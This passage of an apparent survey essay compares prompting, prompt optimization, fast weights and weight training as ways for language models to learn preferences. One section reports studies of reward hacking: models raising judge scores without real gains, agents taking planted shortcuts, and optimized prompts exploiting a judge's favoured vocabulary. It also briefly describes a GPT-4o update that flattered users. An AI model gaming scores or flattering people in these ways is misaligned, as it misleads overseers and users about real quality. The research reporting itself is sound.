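One safeguard is to compare several attempts at the same problem. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does this when training weights. It samples a group of answers, gives each a reward, and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.4. The right answers then have an advantage of about 1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

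*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) keeps the groups but uses words instead of arithmetic. The model's weights stay fixed, and what it learns is stored in a library of written lessons that starts empty.

1. The model answers each practice question five times with the current library in its prompt, and a reward function scores the answers.
2. If a group contains both good and bad answers, the model summarizes each one. Groups in which every answer earned the same reward teach nothing, as in ordinary GRPO.
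3. The model reads the summaries and the library, explains why some answers did better and writes a short lesson.
4. After a batch of questions, the model edits the library. It can add a lesson, delete a poor one, modify one or keep the library as it is.
5. The next batch starts with the edited library.

The team ran this on 100 mathematics problems, going through them three times and editing the library after each pass. It then tested the library on new problems from AIME, a harder competition. With a tool for running code, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 67.9% on the 2025 problems without the library and 73.3% with it. Lessons the model made up without practice didn't help (67.3%). Practising on single answers instead of groups gave 69.3%, and practising without the correct answers gave 68.9%. These results suggest that comparing scored attempts matters, but AIME has only 30 problems a year,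 so the full gain is between one and two problems. The library's scores also compare well with those of smaller models trained by reinforcement learning (see the benchmark comparisons below).

The method seems to need a capable model. On a set of web search questions, lessons raised DeepSeek's first-try success rate from 66.7% to 68.6% but lowered the rate for QwQ-32B, a weaker model, from 27.5% to 25.5%. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so the experiments show that written lessons can carry over to new questions, but not that they can capture what people like.

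### Rewriting the prompt itself

Prompt optimization lets a program rewrite the instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning wastes most of the information in an attempt. If a program fails to compile, for example, the compiler's error message gives the reason, but training uses only a reward of 0. GEPA instead has a language model read the whole record of the attempt.

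GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a better prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate set of questions. The next round revises a prompt from the pool. Always picking the one with the best average could leave GEPA stuck with small variations on one idea, so it draws at random from the prompts that are best on at least one question, favoring those that lead on more questions. It first discards any prompt that another matches or beats on every question. A prompt with a poor average can therefore still be picked if it alone solves a hard question.

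One of the resulting prompts is for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt only told the model to produce a second query. GEPA's version adds that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person could have written this lesson and can check it.

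Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The tasks included mathematics, instruction following and fact checking, but none directly tested human preference. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA could use written explanations from human graders where these exist.

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) suggests that GEPA's elaborate search isn't always necessary. An agent that kept revising a single prompt stayed competitive with GEPA while using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer attempts. The weakness of this method is that a bad instruction, once adopted, passes to every later version of the prompt, whereas GEPA can return to another prompt in its pool.

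A higher score doesn't always mean the model has learned the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from formatting instructions, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made nearly correct answers match the answer key. Such instructions are useful if the format matters to users, but they don't make the model better at mathematics.

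*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) brings prompt optimization closest to RLHF. The system runs two prompts and shows a judge only the outputs. The judge picks the better output according to written criteria and explains its choice, and another language model call uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. On a set of hard instruction-following requests, GPT-4o satisfied 39.9% with the original prompts and 82.4% with the rewritten ones. TextGrad, an older method based on written criticism, reached 84.5%. However, the preferences came from GPT-5, and each request got its own prompt, so the system again improves on one problem at a time. Singhal and colleagues mention an earlier method that does use human preferences, but only to choose among existing prompts.

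### Exploiting a flawed score

All of these methods push a model towards a higher score, and the score may be wrong. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It is a familiar problem in training, and keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent it.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can revise its work in ways that raise a model judge's scores more than human ones. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, using scores and advice from a second copy of the same model. Three people graded each version without knowing its history. The model judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then dropped in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both sets of scores improved steadily.

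The shared history seems to have caused the gap. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to those of the human graders. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even though one of them saw more text. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did. By this standard, the judge in the creative writing experiment was relatively safe, because it scored each passage on its own and a separate judge made the final comparison.

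*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) was an early study of reward hacking through in-context reinforcement learning, and researchers have since found similar behaviour in newer, stronger models. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models are sensitive to incorrect test results when they revise programs. In about 57% of runs in *BAITBENCH* (2026), AI agents took shortcuts that the researchers had planted in machine learning tasks. Asking the agents to reflect on whether each experiment was valid made no difference.

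Optimized prompts can store such a shortcut. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a working system whose optimizer learned to use vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at identifying defects. When Singhal and colleagues had a model check optimized prompts for attempts to game the criteria, it flagged 37% of PrefPO's and 86% of TextGrad's. TextGrad's slightly higher score on instruction following may therefore overstate its quality.

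Training has the same weakness. In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising after the answers' true quality has begun to fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this gap grows predictably with the strength of optimization and that DPO shows a similar decline. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used DPO to train a Gemma model on its own judgments of mathematics answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that was correct didn't change significantly.

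Some evidence suggests that training finds more loopholes than prompting. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with the same number of attempts in simulations of real regulations, with known loopholes left open. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, while repeated prompting with a growing list of those already closed rediscovered 43%. Finding fewer loopholes is an advantage when the score is flawed, but prompting may also be worse at finding good answers.

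The comparison can also go the other way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with an invented example of five possible answers, whose true quality averages 0.31 before optimization. Wahi models training with the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, and prompting as a more limited shift in probabilities. If the score overrates rare bad answers, strong optimization leaves true quality at 0.40 with training and 0.60 with prompting, because the limited shift can't concentrate on the rare answers. If the score overrates a common bad answer, quality falls to about 0.09 with training and 0.04 with prompting, because even a small shift can make a common answer dominate. Real prompts may not shift probabilities in this way, but the example shows why neither method is always safer.

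The two routes differ in what people can control. Developers can read an optimized prompt, remove a suspicious rule or go back to an earlier version, which is much harder with weights. But the penalty in RLHF directly limits how far the model's answers move from where they started. Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits limits only the text, and one short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

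## The case for changing the weights

Researchers who favour training can accept that prompts convey a style and carry lessons from scored attempts. They argue that weight updates can use more evidence, discourage bad answers directly, teach behaviour that no prompt can bring out, and keep working without reminders in the prompt. Most of the experiments behind these arguments involve sorting numbers or answering mathematics and science questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about learning human preferences.

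### More comparisons than a prompt can hold

Human labels are noisy, and the usual remedy is to average over many of them, which training does gradually. Each update follows the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to lower the loss on a batch of comparisons. Over thousands of updates, random errors in the labels partly cancel out, while patterns common to many labels accumulate.

A prompt holds fewer labels to average than a training set, but the 1,400 or so preference pairs that fit in a million-token window are enough to learn one general preference. For example, 1,400 independent labels would estimate the percentage of people who prefer short answers to within about 3 points. But people's preferences depend on what they asked for. If the pairs were spread over 1,000 kinds of request, each kind would get about one, and at the level of agreement between InstructGPT's labelers,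 that one label would go against the usual preference 16% of the time. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would give each kind 33, and the majority of 33 independent labels would almost never be wrong. Real requests overlap, so prompting and training both need fewer comparisons than this suggests.

The best reply is that the averaging can happen before anyone writes the prompt, as when Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka compressed preference pairs into written rules. Short prompts even have a statistical advantage. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of examples needed before a prompt that works on them will also work on new questions grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. A page of rules may therefore need hundreds of examples rather than hundreds of thousands.

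Finding the right prompt is difficult. Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, though I would not put much weight on the proof. Korbak sees a similar problem with prompts that have to meet safety constraints, since no clear rules of thumb speed up the search. RLHF, by contrast, trains on the model's own current answers, so it adjusts the model where that is most useful at each stage.

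Finding the best weights for even a small neural network is NP-hard too, and programs such as GEPA find good prompts without finding the best one.

### Making bad answers less likely

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as making higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Imitating good answers achieves only part of this. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each with a probability proportional to exp(s), where s starts at 0. An imitation step that raises the preferred answer's s by 1 lowers s for each of the others by 0.5, whether or not people dislike them. A DPO step that raises the preferred answer's s by 1 lowers the rejected answer's s by 1 and leaves the third answer's s unchanged.

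| Answer | Start | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 33% | 69% | 67% |
| Rejected | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Not in the data | 33% | 15% | 24% |

DPO's objective subtracts a term for the rejected response, and a prompt has no equivalent. Text in a prompt usually makes similar text more likely, and models sometimes copy the bad examples they see, as a later section describes.

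Still, the contrastive prompts that Gao and Das tested included bad answers and improved the results. Developers can also filter a model's output, which Korbak gives as the simplest way to imitate an aligned model without training one. The program discards any answer that a checker finds unacceptable and samples another, so the results depend on the checker's accuracy. If 20% of answers are bad and the checker catches them all, users never see one, and the program makes an average of 1.25 attempts per question.

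Training is also less precise than the table suggests. In a real model, all answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. DPO can therefore lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, and the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has compared.

### What a prompt cannot change

Transformers pass information between tokens by attention. For each token, a layer assigns a weight to every token that it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted average of vectors called values, one for each of those tokens. The weight on token j is

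exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A prompt in front of a question adds terms to the sum but, within that layer, leaves the scores of the question's own tokens alone. Suppose a question has three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a prompt takes 0.4 of the total. The three weights shrink to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, still in the ratio 5:3:2, and the output becomes

0.4 × (average value from the prompt) + 0.6 × (output without the prompt)

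Training can change the scores themselves, and so can reverse the order.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved this for prefix-tuning in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. Prefix-tuning, from *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), trains vectors to stand in for a prompt's tokens at every layer. Text prompts correspond to only some of the possible prefixes, so a limit on what prefixes can do applies to prompts too.

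A one-layer transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0% because the model still searched for the smallest digits first. When a model had already learned four tasks, including both sorting orders, and picked among them at random, a prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could combine two skills the model had already learned, sorting the digits and adding 1 to each (93% accuracy), but it couldn't teach the model to count how often each digit appeared (1%).

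The number of trained values doesn't explain the prefix's failure. Petrov and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable change to existing weights. With the same number of trained values, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix reached 0%.

This limit may matter little for human preferences if a prompt only has to select behaviour that the base model already has. The limit also holds only within one layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses. A prompt changes the output of lower layers, which changes the scores in higher ones. Petrov and colleagues argue that this indirect effect is still weaker than training, but their models were tiny, and they don't settle how far the limits apply to large ones.

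*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives a different explanation for why prefixes work poorly in modern models. A long prefix takes attention away from the question, while a short one has little influence. Yu and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for text prompts. When a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. Current models still answer different questions differently after long prompts, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

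In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) showed that a suitable transformer can approximate any function in a broad class if given the right prompt. But they also constructed datasets that a given single transformer layer cannot memorize with a prompt of any length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that any transformer can take only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long.

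Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive a limit on prompting from the Bayesian view that a prompt can only update what the model already treats as possible. For example, a model might have learned to predict coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails brings it to about 70%. But no prompt can teach it that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, which changing its weights could do. If such a coin kept landing heads, the model's prediction would climb towards 100%, while a correct predictor would never go above 80%.

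### A trained prefix on a frozen model

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) agree in *ReasonCACHE* that adding examples to a prompt eventually stops helping (see the benchmark comparisons), but they deny that this means the weights have to change. When a model reads a prompt, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. The key helps set the token's attention score. ReasonCACHE is a form of prefix-tuning that trains a short set of keys and values on worked examples while the model's weights stay fixed. The model then loads this trained prefix with every question.

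On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 41.9% with the prefix, higher than with LoRA or with training all the weights on the same examples. Its answers were also 34% shorter than those of the fully trained model. On school mathematics, the prefix beat the best prompt of ordinary examples by 44.8 percentage points with 90% less computing, and it needed 59% less data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, no method improved on the original model's score of about 13%.

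Gupta and colleagues also worked out when a prefix is more flexible than LoRA. For a given text, they counted how many new directions each method can add to the values in one attention layer. A prefix of m vectors can add up to m. LoRA can only change how the layer computes values from the text, so it can add at most r or t directions, whichever is smaller, where r is the rank the developer chooses for LoRA and t is the number of independent directions in the text. The prefix is more flexible when m is above that limit, and LoRA is when m is below it, unless the layer has no room for more directions. With a long, varied text, a prefix of 16 vectors is more flexible than LoRA of rank 8 but not than LoRA of rank 64.

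This is compatible with Petrov's result. A prefix can't change which parts of the question a layer attends to most, but it can add information that the question doesn't contain. The two teams also tested LoRA on different parts of the model, with Petrov's changing the layers that process each token separately and Gupta's changing the keys and values in attention.

ReasonCACHE makes a better case for keeping the weights fixed than for relying on written prompts. Its vectors need not correspond to any text, people can't read them, and finding them takes gradient training. Its tests also cover reasoning rather than preferences, though Gupta and colleagues suggest using the method for other skills.

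### Paying for the prompt at every call

Once a preference is trained into the weights, it applies to every call at no extra cost, whereas a prompt has to be sent with each call. If a developer puts 30,000 tokens of examples before every question and the model answers a million questions, it reads 30 billion tokens of examples. At the price listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, $10 per million tokens, those examples would cost $300,000.

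For comparison, one pass of DPO over 200,000 pairs of 700 tokens each covers 140 million tokens. On a model of the same size, training on a text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, and the starting model also has to read each pair, so the run takes about as much computing as reading 560 million tokens. Processing the prompt uses more computing than this in total after about 19,000 calls. This estimate leaves out the labels, failed runs, testing and the cost of hosting a custom model.

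With caching, a provider stores the keys and values computed from the examples and can charge less for reusing them. For Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges a fortieth of the ordinary input price for cached input.

| Model and method | Price per million prompt tokens | Cost of one million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, no cache | $10 | $300,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cached | $1 | $30,000 |
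| Claude Fable 5.1, cached | $0.25 | $7,500 |

If these prices reflect the computing involved, the break-even point with the DPO run rises from 19,000 calls to about 190,000 at OpenAI's discount and 750,000 at Anthropic's. The table assumes steady traffic that keeps the examples in the cache, so the initial cost of storing them is negligible.

Caching helps less when every user has different examples. Storing 30,000 tokens for five minutes costs $0.375 with Fable 5.1, compared with $0.30 for reading them without a cache. If users ask one question per visit, a million calls with caching cost $375,000. If they ask ten in quick succession, a million calls cost about $44,000.

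A developer may also forget the prompt, a user may remove it, or its influence may fade in a long conversation, which a later section examines. Changing the weights avoids these problems, but it can't guarantee good behaviour either, since people have found prompts that make trained models produce what they normally refuse. Petrov and colleagues infer that alignment training masks unwanted skills without removing them, because in their theory a prompt can't create a skill the model lacks.

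### Correcting a mistake

Changes to the weights persist, which is a drawback when training goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and also removed the update's intended improvements.

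OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that was harder to remove. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the personality, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. For its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against such mentions to the prompt.

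To find the cause in training, OpenAI had to compare answers with and without the creatures and check which rewards favoured the answers that mentioned them. The remedy was in the published prompt, where anyone could read it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on this prompt, which also bans raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI gave users a command to bring the goblins back.

A prompt affects only the calls that include it. A developer can therefore give each user different preferences without the leakage that the Nerdy reward caused, and can edit or withdraw them immediately. But users should not be able to remove a safety rule, so a developer who puts one in a prompt has to keep control of that prompt.

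## The case for combining prompt and weights

Some researchers try to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the strengths of training. They either train a model to infer preferences from a prompt more accurately, or use the prompt to make a small change to the weights while the model is in use. Weights that change temporarily in this way are called fast weights.

### One training step, computed from the prompt

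Reading preference pairs and training on them can amount to the same calculation. Suppose a program describes every answer by a list of numbers, its features, such as one for brevity and one for detail. The reward is w · features, where w says how much each feature counts and starts at zero. For pair i, let dᵢ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

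−log σ(w · dᵢ)

where σ is the logistic function. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − σ(w · dᵢ)) dᵢ, which at w = 0 is simply −dᵢ/2. One training step on all the pairs, with learning rate η, therefore gives

w = (η/2) × Σ dᵢ

For two new answers A and B, let d_new be A's features minus B's. The predicted reward gap between them is

score = w · d_new = (η/2) × Σ (dᵢ · d_new)

A pair raises A's score if its difference points in roughly the same direction as the new pair's, and lowers it if the two point in opposite directions.

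Linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division used in ordinary attention, can compute this sum. The layer takes the dot product of d_new with each dᵢ, multiplies the results by η/2 and adds them up. Its output matches the effect of a training step, although its weights have not changed.

Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (1, 1), d_new = (0.5, 1) and η = 1. The dot products of d₁ and d₂ with d_new are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. The score is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers A is about 0.73.

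This result is a sum, so the order of the pairs can't affect it. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels in every pair turns each dᵢ into −dᵢ, so the score becomes −1 and the probability falls to about 0.27. A language model that reads the pairs as text might change its answer when they are reordered, and might not reverse its preference when the labels are swapped.

Even ordinary training can lose the first one. If the program updated w after each pair, the second update would be smaller because w would already favour the right answer. The score would then depend on the order of the pairs, at 0.82 with d₁ first and 0.94 with d₂ first.

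### Why unlimited examples may not be enough

Sun, Xu and Wei start from nearly the same formula in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They replace the constant η/2 with a matrix U, divide by the number of pairs, and train U on many types of people, each with a different w. Training has a single best solution, but they prove that the trained layer can mispredict some new people's preferences, however many of their pairs are in the prompt.

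However, the average of the dᵢ doesn't grow in proportion to w. With a single feature and every pair differing by exactly 1, someone with w = 1 picks the answer with more of the feature 73% of the time, so the average dᵢ is 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46. For someone with w = 3, the figures are 95% and 0.91. The preference is three times as strong, but the average has only about doubled. If U is set correctly for the first person, the second gets a score of 1.96 instead of 3, and the layer predicts 88% instead of 95%. The layer still picks the right answer here, but with several features, understating the strong preferences can make it pick the wrong one.

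Sun, Xu and Wei propose to record how long people take to choose, since close decisions tend to be slow. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily towards one option, at a speed set by the reward gap, until it reaches a threshold. With a label of +1 for A and −1 for B, and time in suitable units, the model implies

reward gap = ½ × (average label / average response time)

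For a gap of 1, the average label is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For a gap of 3, they are 0.91 and 0.15. The ratio of average label to average time is proportional to the gap, so a linear layer can now give the right prediction for everyone. Computing these averages requires several people with the same preferences to answer each question.

In simulations, response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar type of person from 78% to 89% for the linear layer and from 69% to 88% for GPT-2, a small language model. Accuracy on familiar types fell a little. The team also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-2's accuracy on an unfamiliar group rose from 63% to 71%.

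Sun, Xu and Wei call adaptation from binary labels alone "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a single linear attention layer. Logistic regression can recover w from enough binary labels if the pairs are varied enough, and a deeper transformer could in principle approximate it. GPT-2's weak results without response times show that it didn't learn to do so from this training. Response times also reveal more about preferences between snacks than between essays, because response times for essays depend heavily on how long the answers take to read.

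### Training a model to read its users

A similar approach works with ordinary text. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a separate small learning task and repeats four steps.

1. Choose a user and put a few of that user's labeled pairs in the prompt.
2. Add a new question, for which the same user has also compared two answers.
3. Update the weights with a loss like DPO's, so that the answer this user preferred becomes more likely relative to the other.
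4. Move on to another user.

Users often disagree about the same answers, so the model can't do well by learning one average preference and has to use the pairs in the prompt. This is meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In one version, the model writes a description of the user from the pairs, then answers with that description in its context.

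The training users were invented characters, and language models wrote the answers and chose between them. There were 1,500 characters for general questions. When a character's description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o could pick an answer at random and add a detail to the description to keep later choices consistent. Singh and colleagues then tested the method on new characters and questions. An automatic judge compared each answer with one from the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B.

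| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model with a few pairs in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference training | 72.4% |
| Few-shot preference optimization | 82.6% |
| The same, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Unmodified model with the character's true description in the prompt | 90.9% |

Putting a few preference pairs in the prompt helped less than ordinary preference training, and training the model to use such pairs helped more than either. But the last row comes close to supporting the use of the prompt alone. The unmodified model could already act on a good description, so it mainly lacked the ability to infer one from the pairs.

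The method also worked with real people. Fifty participants labeled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. In 68% of comparisons, they preferred the personalized answer to the unmodified model's. The experiment didn't compare the method with ordinary few-shot prompting, so it doesn't show that people would notice the benefit of the extra training. It also used a model with only 3 billion weights, and larger models may need less extra training to make use of a user's pairs.

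### Writing preferences into fast weights

Training a model on prompts full of labeled pairs doesn't guarantee that it will use the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that small reward models trained this way usually made the same predictions when the labels were reversed. Their remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), makes the labels part of the model's computation.

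Each layer of a transformer has a part that processes tokens one at a time and ends by multiplying by a matrix W. P-TTT uses this matrix as the fast weights in every sixth layer. The model reads both answers in a labeled pair, and the vector that enters W at an answer's last token serves as a summary k of that answer. The update is

new W = W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ belongs to the preferred answer, k⁻ to the rejected one, and v is a vector based on the direction that the model associates with high reward. When the model later scores a new answer with summary k, the update adds

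η v × [(k⁺ − k⁻) · k]

to the matrix's output. In a simplified one-layer version with v pointing along the reward direction, this raises the reward of an answer that resembles the preferred one and lowers the reward of an answer that resembles the rejected one. Once the model has made these updates, it no longer needs the pairs in its prompt. Ordinary training beforehand adjusts the rest of the network so that the updates lead to good predictions.

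This is the same sum as in the derivation, with learned summaries in place of fixed features. The update doesn't depend on the current W, so for given summaries the order of the pairs doesn't matter, even when they arrive one by one. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a single layer, reversing every label exactly reverses the change in the reward gap. The model's prediction may still stay the same. If it starts out favouring A by 2 points and the pairs add 1, reversing the labels leaves A ahead by 1.

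The experiments compared P-TTT with eight other methods, using reward models with about half a billion and 1 billion weights. The strongest rival in five of the six comparisons was the method from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which learns a starting point from which it can quickly fine-tune a few parameters for each new user. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, where guessing would score 50%:

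| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | 120 simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Pairs in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

Performance depends on what the method writes into the fast weights. On the dataset with two types of user, the smaller model scored 75.4% with P-TTT, but 50.1% when the updates instead served to predict the next token, as in an earlier form of test-time training.

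P-TTT also takes little compute, because it doesn't use backpropagation, the pass back through the network that ordinary training uses to compute gradients. It scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model that reread the pairs each time, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

The large gain in the first column came on a fairly easy task. One type of user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and both types appear in training, so the model only has to tell from the four pairs in each test which type it is dealing with. The third column is a better test because 20 of its users are new, and P-TTT beat the prompt there by 6.5 points. All the users were simulated, and the models only judged answers.

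*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change. The hypernetwork takes examples of how a user likes to write as input and outputs a LoRA for the language model on the user's phone. Phones can run such a model but generally can't fine-tune it. Training the hypernetwork across many users takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once and not on the phone. During this training, a model with the examples in its prompt serves as the teacher.

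Augenstein and colleagues report that their method produces answers at least as good as those from prompting or per-user training. They recommend it for lasting traits, such as a person's tone, and the prompt for details of the current request, such as the time and place of a party. This division seems sensible because it leaves space in the prompt for information that soon goes out of date.

### Editing a model without ordinary training

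Examples in a prompt affect an answer through activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that reuses them. It runs a model on up to 130 labeled judgments and averages the outputs of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. It then searches for the heads where inserting these averages most improves the model's judgments. To score a new answer, the method inserts the averages, asks the model whether the answer meets the standard, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The weights don't change, and the examples no longer take up space in the prompt.

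The activation method, applied to the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-VL, chose the better answer on 77.2% of RewardBench, a general test for reward models. The model scored 72.0% unaided, 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt, and 73.6% after LoRA training on 130 examples. The activation method scored 76.1% with only 12 examples, so having more examples doesn't fully explain its lead over the prompt.

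The gap was much wider on a test of length bias, in which the wrong answer is longer than the right one. The model chose correctly 1.4% of the time unaided, 8.7% with eight examples in the prompt and 78.4% with activations from 80 examples. The method is probably well suited to a narrow fault like this, because an average can represent one clear rule better than a mixture of preferences. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* similarly argues that a few examples define the standard better for safety than for mathematics. The method requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

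In weight-space programming, a strong model edits the weights of a weaker one directly. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models 16 examples of a task and access to a small Qwen model's weights. The frontier models could run the small model up to 50 times but could not compute gradients. The tasks were to map one word or number to another, for example a country to its capital, so the experiments did not directly test learning human preferences.

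The editors brought the small model to between 80.5% and 92.6% accuracy with no examples in its prompt, counting unfinished runs. Without their edits, it scored 89.3% with the 16 examples in its prompt and 86.5% to 88.2% after various kinds of training on them. In most runs, the editors measured how the examples shift the model's activations just before it answers, then wrote that shift into the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed only about 8,500 of the model's 494 million weights.

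Some of this success came from the editors' prior knowledge, since they often made up additional examples. When they could use only the 16 examples they received, Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, both below all four kinds of training.

The edits also depended heavily on wording, because many of them work by detecting the exact format of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the task as a question and answer, the small model's accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, while examples in the prompt kept it at 89%. When they told GPT-6 Astra that they would test four particular wordings, its edits averaged 78% on those four but only 21% on five others. This would be a serious weakness in an edit meant to store a preference, since someone who likes short answers wants them however the question is phrased.

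### Moving a prompt into the weights for good

In Anthropic's distillation of its 14 conversations, the unprompted copy of the model learned from text it had not written. In use, though, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, correct this mismatch by training the copy on its own answers. The copy answers a question without the prompt, and at each token the original model, with the prompt, gives its probabilities for the next one. Training then moves the copy's probabilities towards these. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) finds that copying the prompted model's text is faster at first than this method but levels off at a lower score.

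On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without a special prompt and 66.4% with one. A copy distilled in the older way scored 71.0%, and one distilled in the new way scored 76.3%. Oddly, both copies outscored the model they imitated, and some of the gain may come from practice on the same kind of question. Ye and colleagues also found that smaller models did worse with a larger model's notes in their prompts, but could benefit from the same kind of notes through distillation. Their tests covered mathematics, games, medicine and spotting harmful text, all with checkable answers.

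Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, come closer to human feedback by distilling what users say next. In their example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The program shows the model the complaint and recomputes the probability of every token in the original answer. Each token's training signal is

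log [probability with the complaint / probability without it]

If the probability of a token in the explanation falls from 0.60 to 0.15, its signal is log 0.25, or about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. In-Context DPO uses the same ratio to choose among finished answers, but this method uses it to change the weights, so what the model learns can carry over to other questions.

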